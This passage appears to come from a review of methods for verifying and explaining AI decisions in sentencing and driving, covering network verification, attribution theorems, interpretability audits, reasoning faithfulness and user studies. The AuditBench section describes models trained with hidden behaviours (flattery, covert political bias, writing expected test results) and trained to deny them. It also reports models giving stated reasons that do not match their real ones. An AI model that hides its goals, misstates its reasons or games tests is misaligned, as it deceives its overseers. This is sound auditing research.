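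The verifier can split the range at 0.5 and try again. Between 0.4 and 0.5, 2x − 1 is never positive, so the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 0.2. Between 0.5 and 0.6, the second unit outputs 0 and the first at most 0.2. The output is at most 0.2 on each half, which proves the claim for the whole range. If the claim had been that the output stays below 0.15, the verifier could have returned x = 0.4 as a counterexample.

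Each split can double the number of cases, so good tools first look for tighter bounds. One technique replaces each ReLU with a straight line that never lies below it over the range of possible inputs. For a total z between −0.2 and 0.2, that line is 0.5z + 0.1, which makes the first unit at most x − 0.4 and the second at most 0.6 − x. When these bounds are added, x cancels, so the sum is at most 0.2, which proves the claim without any split. This bound is tighter than the one from intervals because it uses the fact that both units depend on the same x.

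### What the tools can handle

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified properties of 45 networks from a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 hidden units (ReLUs), while earlier dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20. The team proved, for example, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Some of the original runs took days, but the same networks are now a standard test with a limit of about two minutes per question.

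That test is part of an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The 2026 round had 553 networks and 3,618 questions, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. The questions were grouped into 30 sets, up from 25 in the round that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winning tool on the main track, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

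The properties were of several kinds:

| Kind of property | Example from the competition |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Small changes to the pixels don't change which traffic sign the network reports |
| Monotonicity | A network used in a database gives a larger estimate for a larger input |
| Correct advice | A collision-avoidance network gives suitable advice for a range of positions and speeds |
| Physical limits | Predicted settings for a power grid break its operating limits by no more than a set tolerance |
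| Stability | A controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable from a range of starting states |

Monotonicity is the property a court might want. A defendant could reasonably demand proof that a clean record never raises a score. For the toy risk score, the proof takes one line: changing A from 0 to 1 adds 0.30 + 0.20Y, which is positive at any age. If a neural network produced the score, the verifier would have to compare two runs of the same network on two different files. The competition's older format for writing properties couldn't express such a comparison, but a version released in 2026 can. An auditor could use it to write "two defendants whose files differ only in race always get the same score".

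Researchers propose the problems and often shrink the networks to make them manageable, so a success rate of 94% doesn't mean that tools can verify 94% of the networks in use. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million weights, accounted for only 18 questions. The vision transformers, a type of image network, had two or three layers and classified only about 60% of their test images correctly. The problems closest to driving were also small. One used a cut-down object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels. Another had 45 questions about traffic signs, based on three photographs for each of three networks.

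Developers can train a network so that a verifier can prove it withstands small changes to its input, but this reduces its accuracy. In one set of tests on small photographs, a network trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range classified 84% of images correctly, and the verifier could guarantee the answer for 66%. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57% correctly, with guarantees for 35%.

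Verifiers also have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but accepting a proof means trusting the tool that produced it. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the tool in fourth place and one for the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, had none. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs on rounded numbers, and an input right at the edge of a property can pass on one machine and fail on another.

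### Writing down what to prove

The collision-avoidance networks take five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so an engineer can define "far away" as a range of values. Nobody can define "a pedestrian" as a range of pixel values, because the definition would have to include every camera frame with a pedestrian in it, in any clothes, posture and weather, and exclude every frame without one. An engineer who had such a definition could use it to recognise pedestrians without training a network.

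Researchers usually settle for a box around a single photograph, containing all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than, say, 2 brightness levels out of 255. There are an enormous number of these images, but they all look the same to a person. Suppose the photograph shows a pedestrian in a dark coat in front of a pale wall. If the pedestrian moves one pixel to the left, some pixels at the edge of the coat change from about 200 to about 40, and the new frame is far outside the box. A proof for the box rules out errors caused by faint noise in that photograph, but it doesn't cover the next frame of the same video.

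Some of the competition's problems define regions in more meaningful terms, such as distance or camera movement. In one, a second network draws a camera image of a vehicle ahead, given the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier checks that the distance estimated from the image matches the distance given. This allows a region to be defined as "a vehicle between 20 and 21 metres ahead", but the proof covers only images that the second network can draw, and real roads may look different. Another problem set uses detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms to work out how each pixel changes as a camera moves. Its regions cover movements of only around a hundredth of a millimetre.

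"A just sentence" is hard to specify for other reasons. A risk score has few inputs, and people can read them, so an auditor can write down properties such as monotonicity or indifference to race. But whether a sentence is just depends partly on facts that are not in the file, and judges who have read the same file still disagree. Even proving only that a score is fair requires choosing among measures of fairness that can conflict. A verifier can check the chosen property but not whether it was the right one to choose.

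### How hard verification is

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of them. Each ReLU either passes on its total or outputs zero, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations to consider, a number with 91 digits. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification remains hard in this sense even with a single hidden layer and a single output.

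These results concern the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. Reluplex could ignore many of the ReLUs in the aircraft networks, which reduced the search by a factor of ten or more.

Some researchers went further and argued that verification must take exponential time in the worst case. They relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproved assumption about logic puzzles in which a solver looks for yes-or-no values that make a formula true. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) used the hypothesis in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* to argue that essentially the best possible method is to list, by brute force, every region of inputs in which the network behaves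 like a linear formula.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method for a standard form of the puzzle with n variables, with a running time of 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n. The argument that brute force is optimal relied on the hypothesis, so it no longer holds, although a better method for networks doesn't follow automatically. The proofs of NP-completeness still stand because they never used the hypothesis.

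The refutation doesn't make verifiers any faster in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper that its algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every possibility on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a puzzle large enough for the algorithm to do better.

### Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

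SHAP and integrated gradients explain a model's output by giving each input a share of the difference between that output and a reference output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive share does not imply that raising the input would raise the output, and that an input with a share of zero can still matter.

Three invented risk scores show why. Each uses only the number of prior arrests, and each equals 0.60 for a defendant with five. The reference is a person with no prior arrests.

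| | Score at 0 arrests | Score at 4 | Score at 5 | Share for arrests | Effect of one arrest fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Falls by 0.08 |
| Score B | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Rises by 0.08 |
| Score C | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0 | Falls by 0.08 |

Because there is only one input, its share must equal the whole difference between the score at five arrests and the score at none. The share is the same under A and B, but removing one arrest from the record would help the defendant under A and hurt him under B. Under C the share is zero, even though removing the arrest would help him exactly as much as under A.

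The general theorem requires assumptions about the method, the input and the model. The method must be complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the output and the average reference output. It must also be linear, meaning that if the model adds up separate functions of each input, an input's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions. The input must be free to vary around its actual value, and some reference values must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The models under consideration must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the person with a simple bent line further away. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

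Under these assumptions, for any share and any behaviour near the person, some model has both. Suppose a user wants to know from the share alone whether a model responds to an input. Let the sensitivity be the rate at which the user correctly answers "yes" and the specificity the rate at which the user correctly answers "no", each for the least favourable model. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

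Tossing a coin gives a sum of exactly 1, so no rule based on the share can guarantee anything better.

A worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often the methods mislead people in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a very simple family of one-input formulas with a random coefficient, the share has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on eight public datasets, including one on credit approval, and SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance on almost all of them. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images.

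The theorem does not cover every case. If a model only adds up weighted inputs, as many points-based risk scores do, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient is reliable for a sufficiently small change in an input. A proof can also help to exclude misleading cases. For example, an auditor who has proved that a score never falls as arrests rise can rule out B and C.

The most useful way around this problem is to test the change directly. Running the score on the defendant's file with four arrests instead of five distinguishes A from B at once. Broader questions take more runs. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels that form a watermark. About 20,000 runs would detect a response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. The number of runs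 grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so this approach works better for a risk score with few inputs than for a camera frame.

Retraining a model can change the explanation of its scores even when its accuracy stays the same. Prior arrests and prior convictions tend to rise together, so a vendor could train two equally accurate scores, one relying mainly on arrests and the other on convictions. Any single ranking of the inputs would be wrong about at least one of these scores, unless it left arrests and convictions unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are closely correlated. (Here "complete" means that the ranking leaves no inputs unranked, and does not refer to the sum of the shares.) A defendant who challenges a score needs a ranking that is faithful to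 the version that produced it, even if the next version would need a different ranking.

### Limits on certifying fairness and correctness

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that post-hoc explanations can never certify that a model reasons fairly. In their hypothetical example, two loan applicants differ only in their group and both get credit, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt. They argue that observed data cannot establish fair reasoning without assumptions about what causes what.

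A counterfactual test that changes only the entry for race needs no assumptions about society. Such assumptions are needed to estimate what a defendant's score would have been if he had been born into another group, because his address and his history with the police might also have been different, and even full access to the model cannot show how.

Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), in *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, consider whether a digital computer can guarantee correct answers, even with unlimited time and memory. The difficulty comes from numbers with endless decimals. Suppose scores above 0.60 are rated high, and a program reading a score one digit at a time has found only zeros after 0.6. A later digit might still put the score above the threshold, so the program must either risk a wrong answer or keep reading, possibly forever.

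They prove that for some classification tasks with such inputs, every algorithm gets at least one case wrong. They also prove that no general learning algorithm can recover every network from examples of its behaviour, even though a correct network exists. They conclude that in these settings a digital computer may be unable to meet legal demands such as transparency and a right to explanation.

The result depends on how the task is described, and it uses a definition of trustworthiness that Boche and colleagues acknowledge is strict. Both failures disappear if the inputs have a fixed number of decimal places. A risk score calculated from whole numbers of arrests and years is therefore unaffected, and its vendor can't cite the theorem to justify leaving the score unexplained. Driving software also works with rounded numbers, since a digital camera records brightness in fixed steps. However,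 Boche and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can determine in general which rounded values faithfully represent the original problem. Engineers therefore have to test whether the numbers from a car's camera capture enough of the road.

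## Tests of the methods against known answers

An investigator usually has no independent record of why a network made a decision, so a wrong explanation can look as convincing as a right one. To find out how often the methods are right, researchers test them on models whose reasons they already know, either because they can read the model or because they planted the behaviour. For behaviour that nobody planted, they can change the input and see what the model does.

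### Scrambled networks and a readable model

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, the heat maps that mark the pixels a network supposedly relied on. They replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, one layer after another, starting nearest the output. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so its maps should differ from those of the trained network. With some methods they did, but with guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM the maps barely changed, because these methods mainly pick out edges in the picture. An engineer looking at such a map of a stopped school bus would see the outline of the bus and might conclude that the network had recognised it. A method that passes the test may still be wrong, since passing only shows that the map depends on the weights.

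A readable model allows a stricter test. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) built one to identify people who had had a heart attack, using a 2022 health survey of 442,067 Americans. The model adds up a separate curve for each answer, such as age or general health, plus terms for some pairs of answers. The researchers could therefore calculate exactly how much each input mattered across the population and check whether SHAP and LIME ranked the inputs correctly.

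The tests used Kendall's τ to measure how well the explainer's ranking of the inputs agreed with the correct one. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of inputs ranked in the right order minus the number ranked in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.

| Explainer | Model explained | Samples | τ | Pairs in the right order |
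|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | The readable model | 25 | 0.724 | 86% |
| SHAP | The readable model | 500 | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME | The readable model | Any number tried | About 0.63 | 81% |
| SHAP | A separate opaque model | 10,000 | 0.884 | 94% |

More samples improved SHAP's ranking but not LIME's. LIME's top ten inputs included only about six of the ten that truly mattered most. This may be partly because LIME describes the model's behaviour around one person at a time, and averaging those descriptions doesn't exactly measure importance across a population. The last row also mixes two kinds of disagreement. SHAP may have described the opaque model well, but that model may have relied on different inputs, as equally accurate models can.

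The test checked only how the explainers ranked inputs for the whole population. A defendant wants to know about his own score, and an explainer could get the overall ranking right and still be wrong about that score. The test also included no attempts to mislead the explainers, although they can be deceived.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also found that their readable model performed almost as well as the best of nine other models. Given one person who had had a heart attack and one who hadn't, the readable model gave the heart attack patient the higher score 84.3% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the best other model. On data like these, there is little reason to build an opaque model and then estimate what it is doing.

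### Finding a planted behaviour

Nobody has a readable version of a large language model to check these methods against, so researchers plant a behaviour in a model and see whether an investigator can find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. One version flattered its users, another quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gave only positive feedback to researchers from one company.

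The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training a model either on conversations that displayed the behaviour or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using two methods, one more effective than the other. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator was an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and work through a task in many steps. It questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. The agent did 16 runs for each model with each set of tools, or 896 runs per set.

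The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best prompting tool. In that tool, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts, and the agent received all the replies. The agent succeeded in 53.2% and 51.6% of runs with two similar tools.

Tools that read or altered the model's internal states helped less, and only on some models. The table gives the average for five of them.

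| How the behaviour was planted | Training against admitting it | Effect of internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Almost none, at about 34% |
| Documents | Stronger | Down by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down by 3.8 percentage points |

Activation oracles were among the better internal tools, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. The agent did worst with a tool that altered the activations to make the model more honest. It succeeded in only 22.3% of those runs, because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those.

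Even a weak tool could make a large difference in a particular case. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On the version easiest to audit, the agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with each of two prompting tools, including the one that did best overall. For the model that favoured one company's researchers, no internal tool helped, but with a prompting tool the agent found the answer in nearly every run on the easier versions.

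Some of the failures were due to the agent rather than the tools. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder picked up patterns related to the format of programming competitions, a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may get more out of the same tools. The results therefore depend on the agent as well as the tool, and they don't establish how much information the tool provides.

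These percentages are also hard to convert into a success rate for a real audit. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest, and nobody knows which type a real hidden fault would resemble. A run could count as successful even if it included nine wrong guesses. The agent also knew there was something to find, so the test doesn't measure how often it would have reported a fault in a model that had none.

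### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested three internal tools on behaviour that had arisen without anyone planting it. One of the tools was the activation oracle, which Karvonen had helped to develop. Their system for collecting cases is called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, and works in four steps:

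1. A language model answers several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. A second model reads the answers and picks out surprising behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and counts how often the behaviour still occurs. It usually runs 10 to 15 of these experiments on each behaviour.
4. A judge, also a language model, checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

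In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program. In 26 of 30 answers, it misstated the range of numbers the program could produce. The program took a random whole number smaller than a quantity called "max" and added another called "min", so the result could be larger than "max". When the agent renamed the two quantities "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 answers.

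Each experiment supplies a question with a known answer: whether a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. Karvonen and colleagues counted the answer as yes if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed the rate by at most 15. They left out the cases in between.

They then asked other AI models to predict the answers for Gemma. In the basic condition, the predictor saw only the conversation and the proposed edit. In the other conditions, it could also consult one of the tools up to five times. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher probability than a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5.

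| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any of the predictions, and two made Gemini's much worse. The result was the same when the researchers studied a different model, Qwen3-8B, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better prompts and settings for the tools.

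The predictors could read internal states but were not allowed to change anything. The researchers got the right answers by editing the prompt and rerunning the model, so a predictor that could do the same would not have had to predict. Being able to change the activations would have helped nearly as much. The result therefore counts against working out causes from a description of the activations, but not against counterfactual tests or interventions, which the researchers used to get the right answers.

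The tools mostly failed because they described what was present but not what caused what. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but they stated the connection between the two in only three of the 479 cases in which the edit changed the behaviour.

The details it did mention could be misleading. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped Gemma from looking up the channel. The descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default made no difference. With this tool, the main predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% when the edit changed Gemma's behaviour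 and rose from 74% to 81% when it didn't.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that internal tools sometimes helped with planted behaviour, but not here, because narrow training leaves traces that look out of place. If a model's activations keep referring to Russia while it is discussing a recipe, an investigator has a lead. Natural behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt. The activations would represent that anyway, so finding it there doesn't show that it had any effect. The tasks also differed, since *AuditBench* involved finding what was odd about a model, while CHIVE involved finding what had produced a particular answer, which is closer to what a defendant wants to know.

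An internal tool might still be useful for suggesting causes that nobody would have thought of. In the best-known example, a model replied in Russian to an English message, and researchers traced this to badly translated training data with the help of a natural-language autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older models a description of this behaviour and asked for five possible causes. One model listed the right cause among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six. The autoencoder may have helped the researchers choose among explanations, but it wasn't the only way to find this one.

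CHIVE is also biased, because it only includes behaviour that someone could explain by editing the prompt, and internal tools are most needed when no such edit is available. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model behaved well because it classified the situation as a test. The tools might do better on such questions, but nobody has a set of known answers to test them against.

### Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

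When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the answer may not follow from the reasoning, which a reader can notice. The answer may also follow from the reasoning without depending on it, so that the model would have given the same answer whatever it had written. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests for this second failure by changing the intermediate steps and checking whether the answer changes with them. A model that fails this test, even though its answer agrees with its reasoning, may be taking a shortcut from the question to the answer.

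Another test puts a cue in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues took accounts of personal disputes from an internet forum and added the user's opinion about whether the writer was in the wrong. They ran each prompt with and without the opinion and collected 150 cases per model in which the opinion changed the answer. Then they asked the model why it had given that answer. Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to the user's opinion in about 1% of these cases, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B in none. On exam questions with a planted hint, the figures were 9% and 38%.

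The researchers also asked the models directly whether the answer would have been different without the cue. Qwen3-8B answered yes nearly every time, whether or not that was true, and Qwen3.5-397B almost always answered no. Neither model's answers were much use, although training on CHIVE's experiments improved both models.

Unfaithful reasons also occur without planted cues. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, and in its reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was also first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

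Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks, which would be a reason to ask the model about its own behaviour. They trained two small models on the same data about how one of them behaved, and compared their predictions. The model predicting its own behaviour did no better than the other, and swapping their roles gave the same result. An earlier study with the same pair of models did find that a model had an advantage on its own behaviour, but in a narrower test with planted hints, so the question is still open.

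The result may also depend on the model. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) measures how much less likely a model's answer becomes when researchers remove internal features that the answer shares with the written reasoning. In two Gemma models, this effect shrank in the early and middle layers and recovered towards the end, while in Qwen models it stayed about the same throughout. A court that used a language model would have to test that particular model.

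### Driving models that give reasons in words

Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, are built on language models. They take in camera images, write a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian", and then output a planned path for the next few seconds. If the sentence determined the path, an investigator could read it to learn why the car acted as it did. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns against assuming that it does, and distinguishes language that a system uses to plan from language that only helps in training or explains the plan afterwards.

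Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained models with and without written reasoning on about 50,000 samples from real driving. Leaving out the reasoning made little difference to the quality of the planned paths, but leaving out the data on the car's own motion and route made a large difference. A model given only those data, without images or reasoning, planned at least as well as one given everything. This result reflects the test as well as the models, because a car going straight at a steady speed will usually carry on that way, so a model can predict most recorded paths without images of the road.

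Song and colleagues compared models trained differently, which doesn't show whether a given model uses the reasons it writes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, addressed this by editing the reasons written by four trained models. They might change "nudge left" to "nudge right" and have the model plan again from the same images. They subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording, because any change to the text can shift the planned path a little. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

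Three of the models were tested on the same 349 recorded driving events. The table gives the effects of the edits as percentages of the effect of blanking the cameras.

| Model | Effect of deleting the reason | Effect of rewriting the decision | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

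The last column covers scenes in which the model had said it would move left or right. AutoVLA's path usually matched what it had said, including in 187 of 202 scenes from another dataset. But rewriting the stated decision had a fairly small effect, smaller than that of deleting the text. The words and the path probably both come from the same source, such as the images or the driving instruction the model receives. A passenger could use AutoVLA's sentence to predict where the car was about to go, but an investigator couldn't treat it as the cause of the car's path.

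Of the four models, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its path most in response to a rewritten decision, but its stated direction predicted where the path ended no better than chance. Deleting its stated reason had no more effect than rewording it, so the model evidently gets the information it needs from elsewhere, although a false reason can push it off course. Telling the fourth model, ORION, to go the opposite way had no more effect than a harmless rewording.

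The figures for left and right may overstate how often the Alpamayo models' reasons contradict their paths. If a car nudges right to get around a truck on a road that bends left, it can finish to the left of where it was heading, and the comparison would count this as a contradiction. This can happen because the reasons describe movement relative to the scene, while the path is a list of points. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which tries to check a model's reasons against its path while the car is driving, identifies this mismatch as a central difficulty.

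Manalu and colleagues also edited the images. They erased the object named in the model's stated reason, along with its shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that the words do depend on the camera images. But the path didn't always change when the words did. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan changed from nudging right to nudging left, and the path stayed about the same.

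Other studies of driving models had similar results, though each is limited. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasons with contradictory ones in a single scene, and the model's path didn't change at all. The study also gave 13 models 7,285 questions about what affects a car in a given scene, such as whether it would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model got 70.6% right, where guessing would have got about 46%. The models' scores on these questions were barely related to the accuracy of their paths. The model with the most accurate paths got only 55% of the questions right, and across all 13 models the correlation between score and path error was −0.1. With so few models, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

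In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared Alpamayo before and after training that rewards better driving. Across 200 scenes, the paths often improved while the reasons stayed the same or got worse. If the reasons produced the paths, the two should have improved together more often.

Several groups are trying to make the decisions and reasons a driving model states match the path it plans. *Commit2Drive* (2026) reports that the decisions stated by one model, MindDrive, contradicted its planned path on the vast majority of frames in a standard test. It has the model state a commitment, such as slowing to a certain speed, and trains it to plan a path that satisfies that commitment. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) builds training examples using paths from a rule-based planner and reasons from the planner's record of which rules and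 safety checks applied. The examples, at least, therefore contain true reasons.

Foutter and colleagues train a second model to detect when the scene, the reasons and the path don't fit together, and reward the driving model for making them fit. Their model also responded better to rare situations. But as they point out, a model can pass every consistency check and still compute its path some other way. A network trained on a planner's true reasons could likewise learn to imitate the words and the path separately. Better consistency would make it easier to tell from the words what a car is about to do, but an investigator would still have to change the words or the scene and run the model again to learn why it did something.

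### Applying the results to risk scores and cars

The heart-attack model is the closest match to a court's risk score, since both turn the answers on a form into a single number. If a vendor allows queries but won't release its formula, the results support using SHAP with many samples to learn which inputs matter most overall, and give less support to LIME.

*AuditBench* and CHIVE are informative only if the court's tool is a language model. In that case, the results of the tests with planted cues are the most worrying, because a case file contains many opinions from other people. A prosecutor's remark that the defendant is dangerous could raise the score while the model's explanation mentioned only the arrests. A defence expert with access to the model could check for this by deleting the remark and running the file again several times. A CHIVE investigation of about a dozen experiments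 costs about $2 in fees for the investigating model.

The tests with planted and natural behaviour didn't include any ordinary driving networks. Sparse autoencoders and probes might do better or worse on them than on language models. In a comparable test, engineers would train copies of a driving network to have a known fault, such as missing a school bus's stop arm in low sun. Investigators would get these mixed in with sound copies and have to identify the faulty ones. Including sound copies would also make it possible to measure false alarms, which *AuditBench* did not do.

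The evidence is more direct for driving models that write reasons, but it comes from research models planning paths for recorded scenes. Suppose a car running such a model drives past a stopped school bus after writing "continue past the parked bus". The sentence suggests that the model mistook the school bus for a parked one. An engineer can check by changing the sentence to "stop for the school bus" and having the model plan again from the same frames. If the new path still goes past the bus, correcting the sentence wasn't enough, and the engineer has to look for the fault elsewhere in the model.

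## Experiments on people who are given explanations

An explanation can be faithful and still not help the person who reads it. A judge might learn that a score of 8 out of 10 rests mainly on prior arrests, find that sensible, and never notice that the arrests belong to another man. To find out how often people miss such mistakes, researchers give them a model's advice, make sure some of it is wrong, and compare those who see an explanation with those who don't. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance. Defendants and passengers are in a different position because they don't make the decision and can only accept or object to it.

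### Catching a model's mistakes

In 2021 Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The models behaved identically, but some people could see the formula and others saw only the predicted price. Those who saw the formula were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

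In one sample from this work, people's estimates were off by $331,000 on average when they worked alone and by $232,000 when they had a model's help, while the model alone was off by $200,000. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in seven other studies of explanations, where people did better with the model's help than alone, but the model alone did best. People would have done better by copying every answer the model gave, so the improvement doesn't show that explanations help people catch mistakes.

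Bansal and colleagues therefore recruited 1,626 people for tasks on which the model was about as accurate as they were. Some judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The model got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions right. Participants who had the model's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME usually provided the explanation by highlighting words. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for the model's answer, even when it was wrong.

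On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the model's answer and confidence. When they also saw highlighted words, they were right 88% of the time, so the explanation added nothing measurable on average. For both the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

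The book reviews were an exception, because explanations raised accuracy by 5% on the reviews that the model got wrong. Most people could judge these reviews correctly on their own, and they found out after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the model make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. Judges rarely get such feedback, because reoffending may come to light only years after the sentence.

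### An explanation that left out race

A vendor could also choose an explanation because it makes a model look acceptable. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with law students and a model for bail decisions. The students had said that such a model should ignore race and gender and should consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers deliberately built a model that did the reverse. It used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail to predict who would flee or commit another crime, and one of its rules rated Black men who paid no rent as risky.

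They then wrote three simpler sets of rules to explain the model. Each agreed with the model's rating for at least 97% of defendants in a test sample. An explanation could do this without mentioning race, because other facts in the records could stand in for it. Each of 41 students saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

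| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but this didn't prevent the high ratings. With only about ten students in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, though a gap as wide as 9% to 88% is unlikely to be chance. The study measured willingness to deploy a model, and the students did not decide any cases.

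Six other students could use software to request different explanations of the model, including how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish how well this approach works, but the result suggests that defence lawyers should be able to choose the questions an explanation answers.

### When explanations reduce over-reliance

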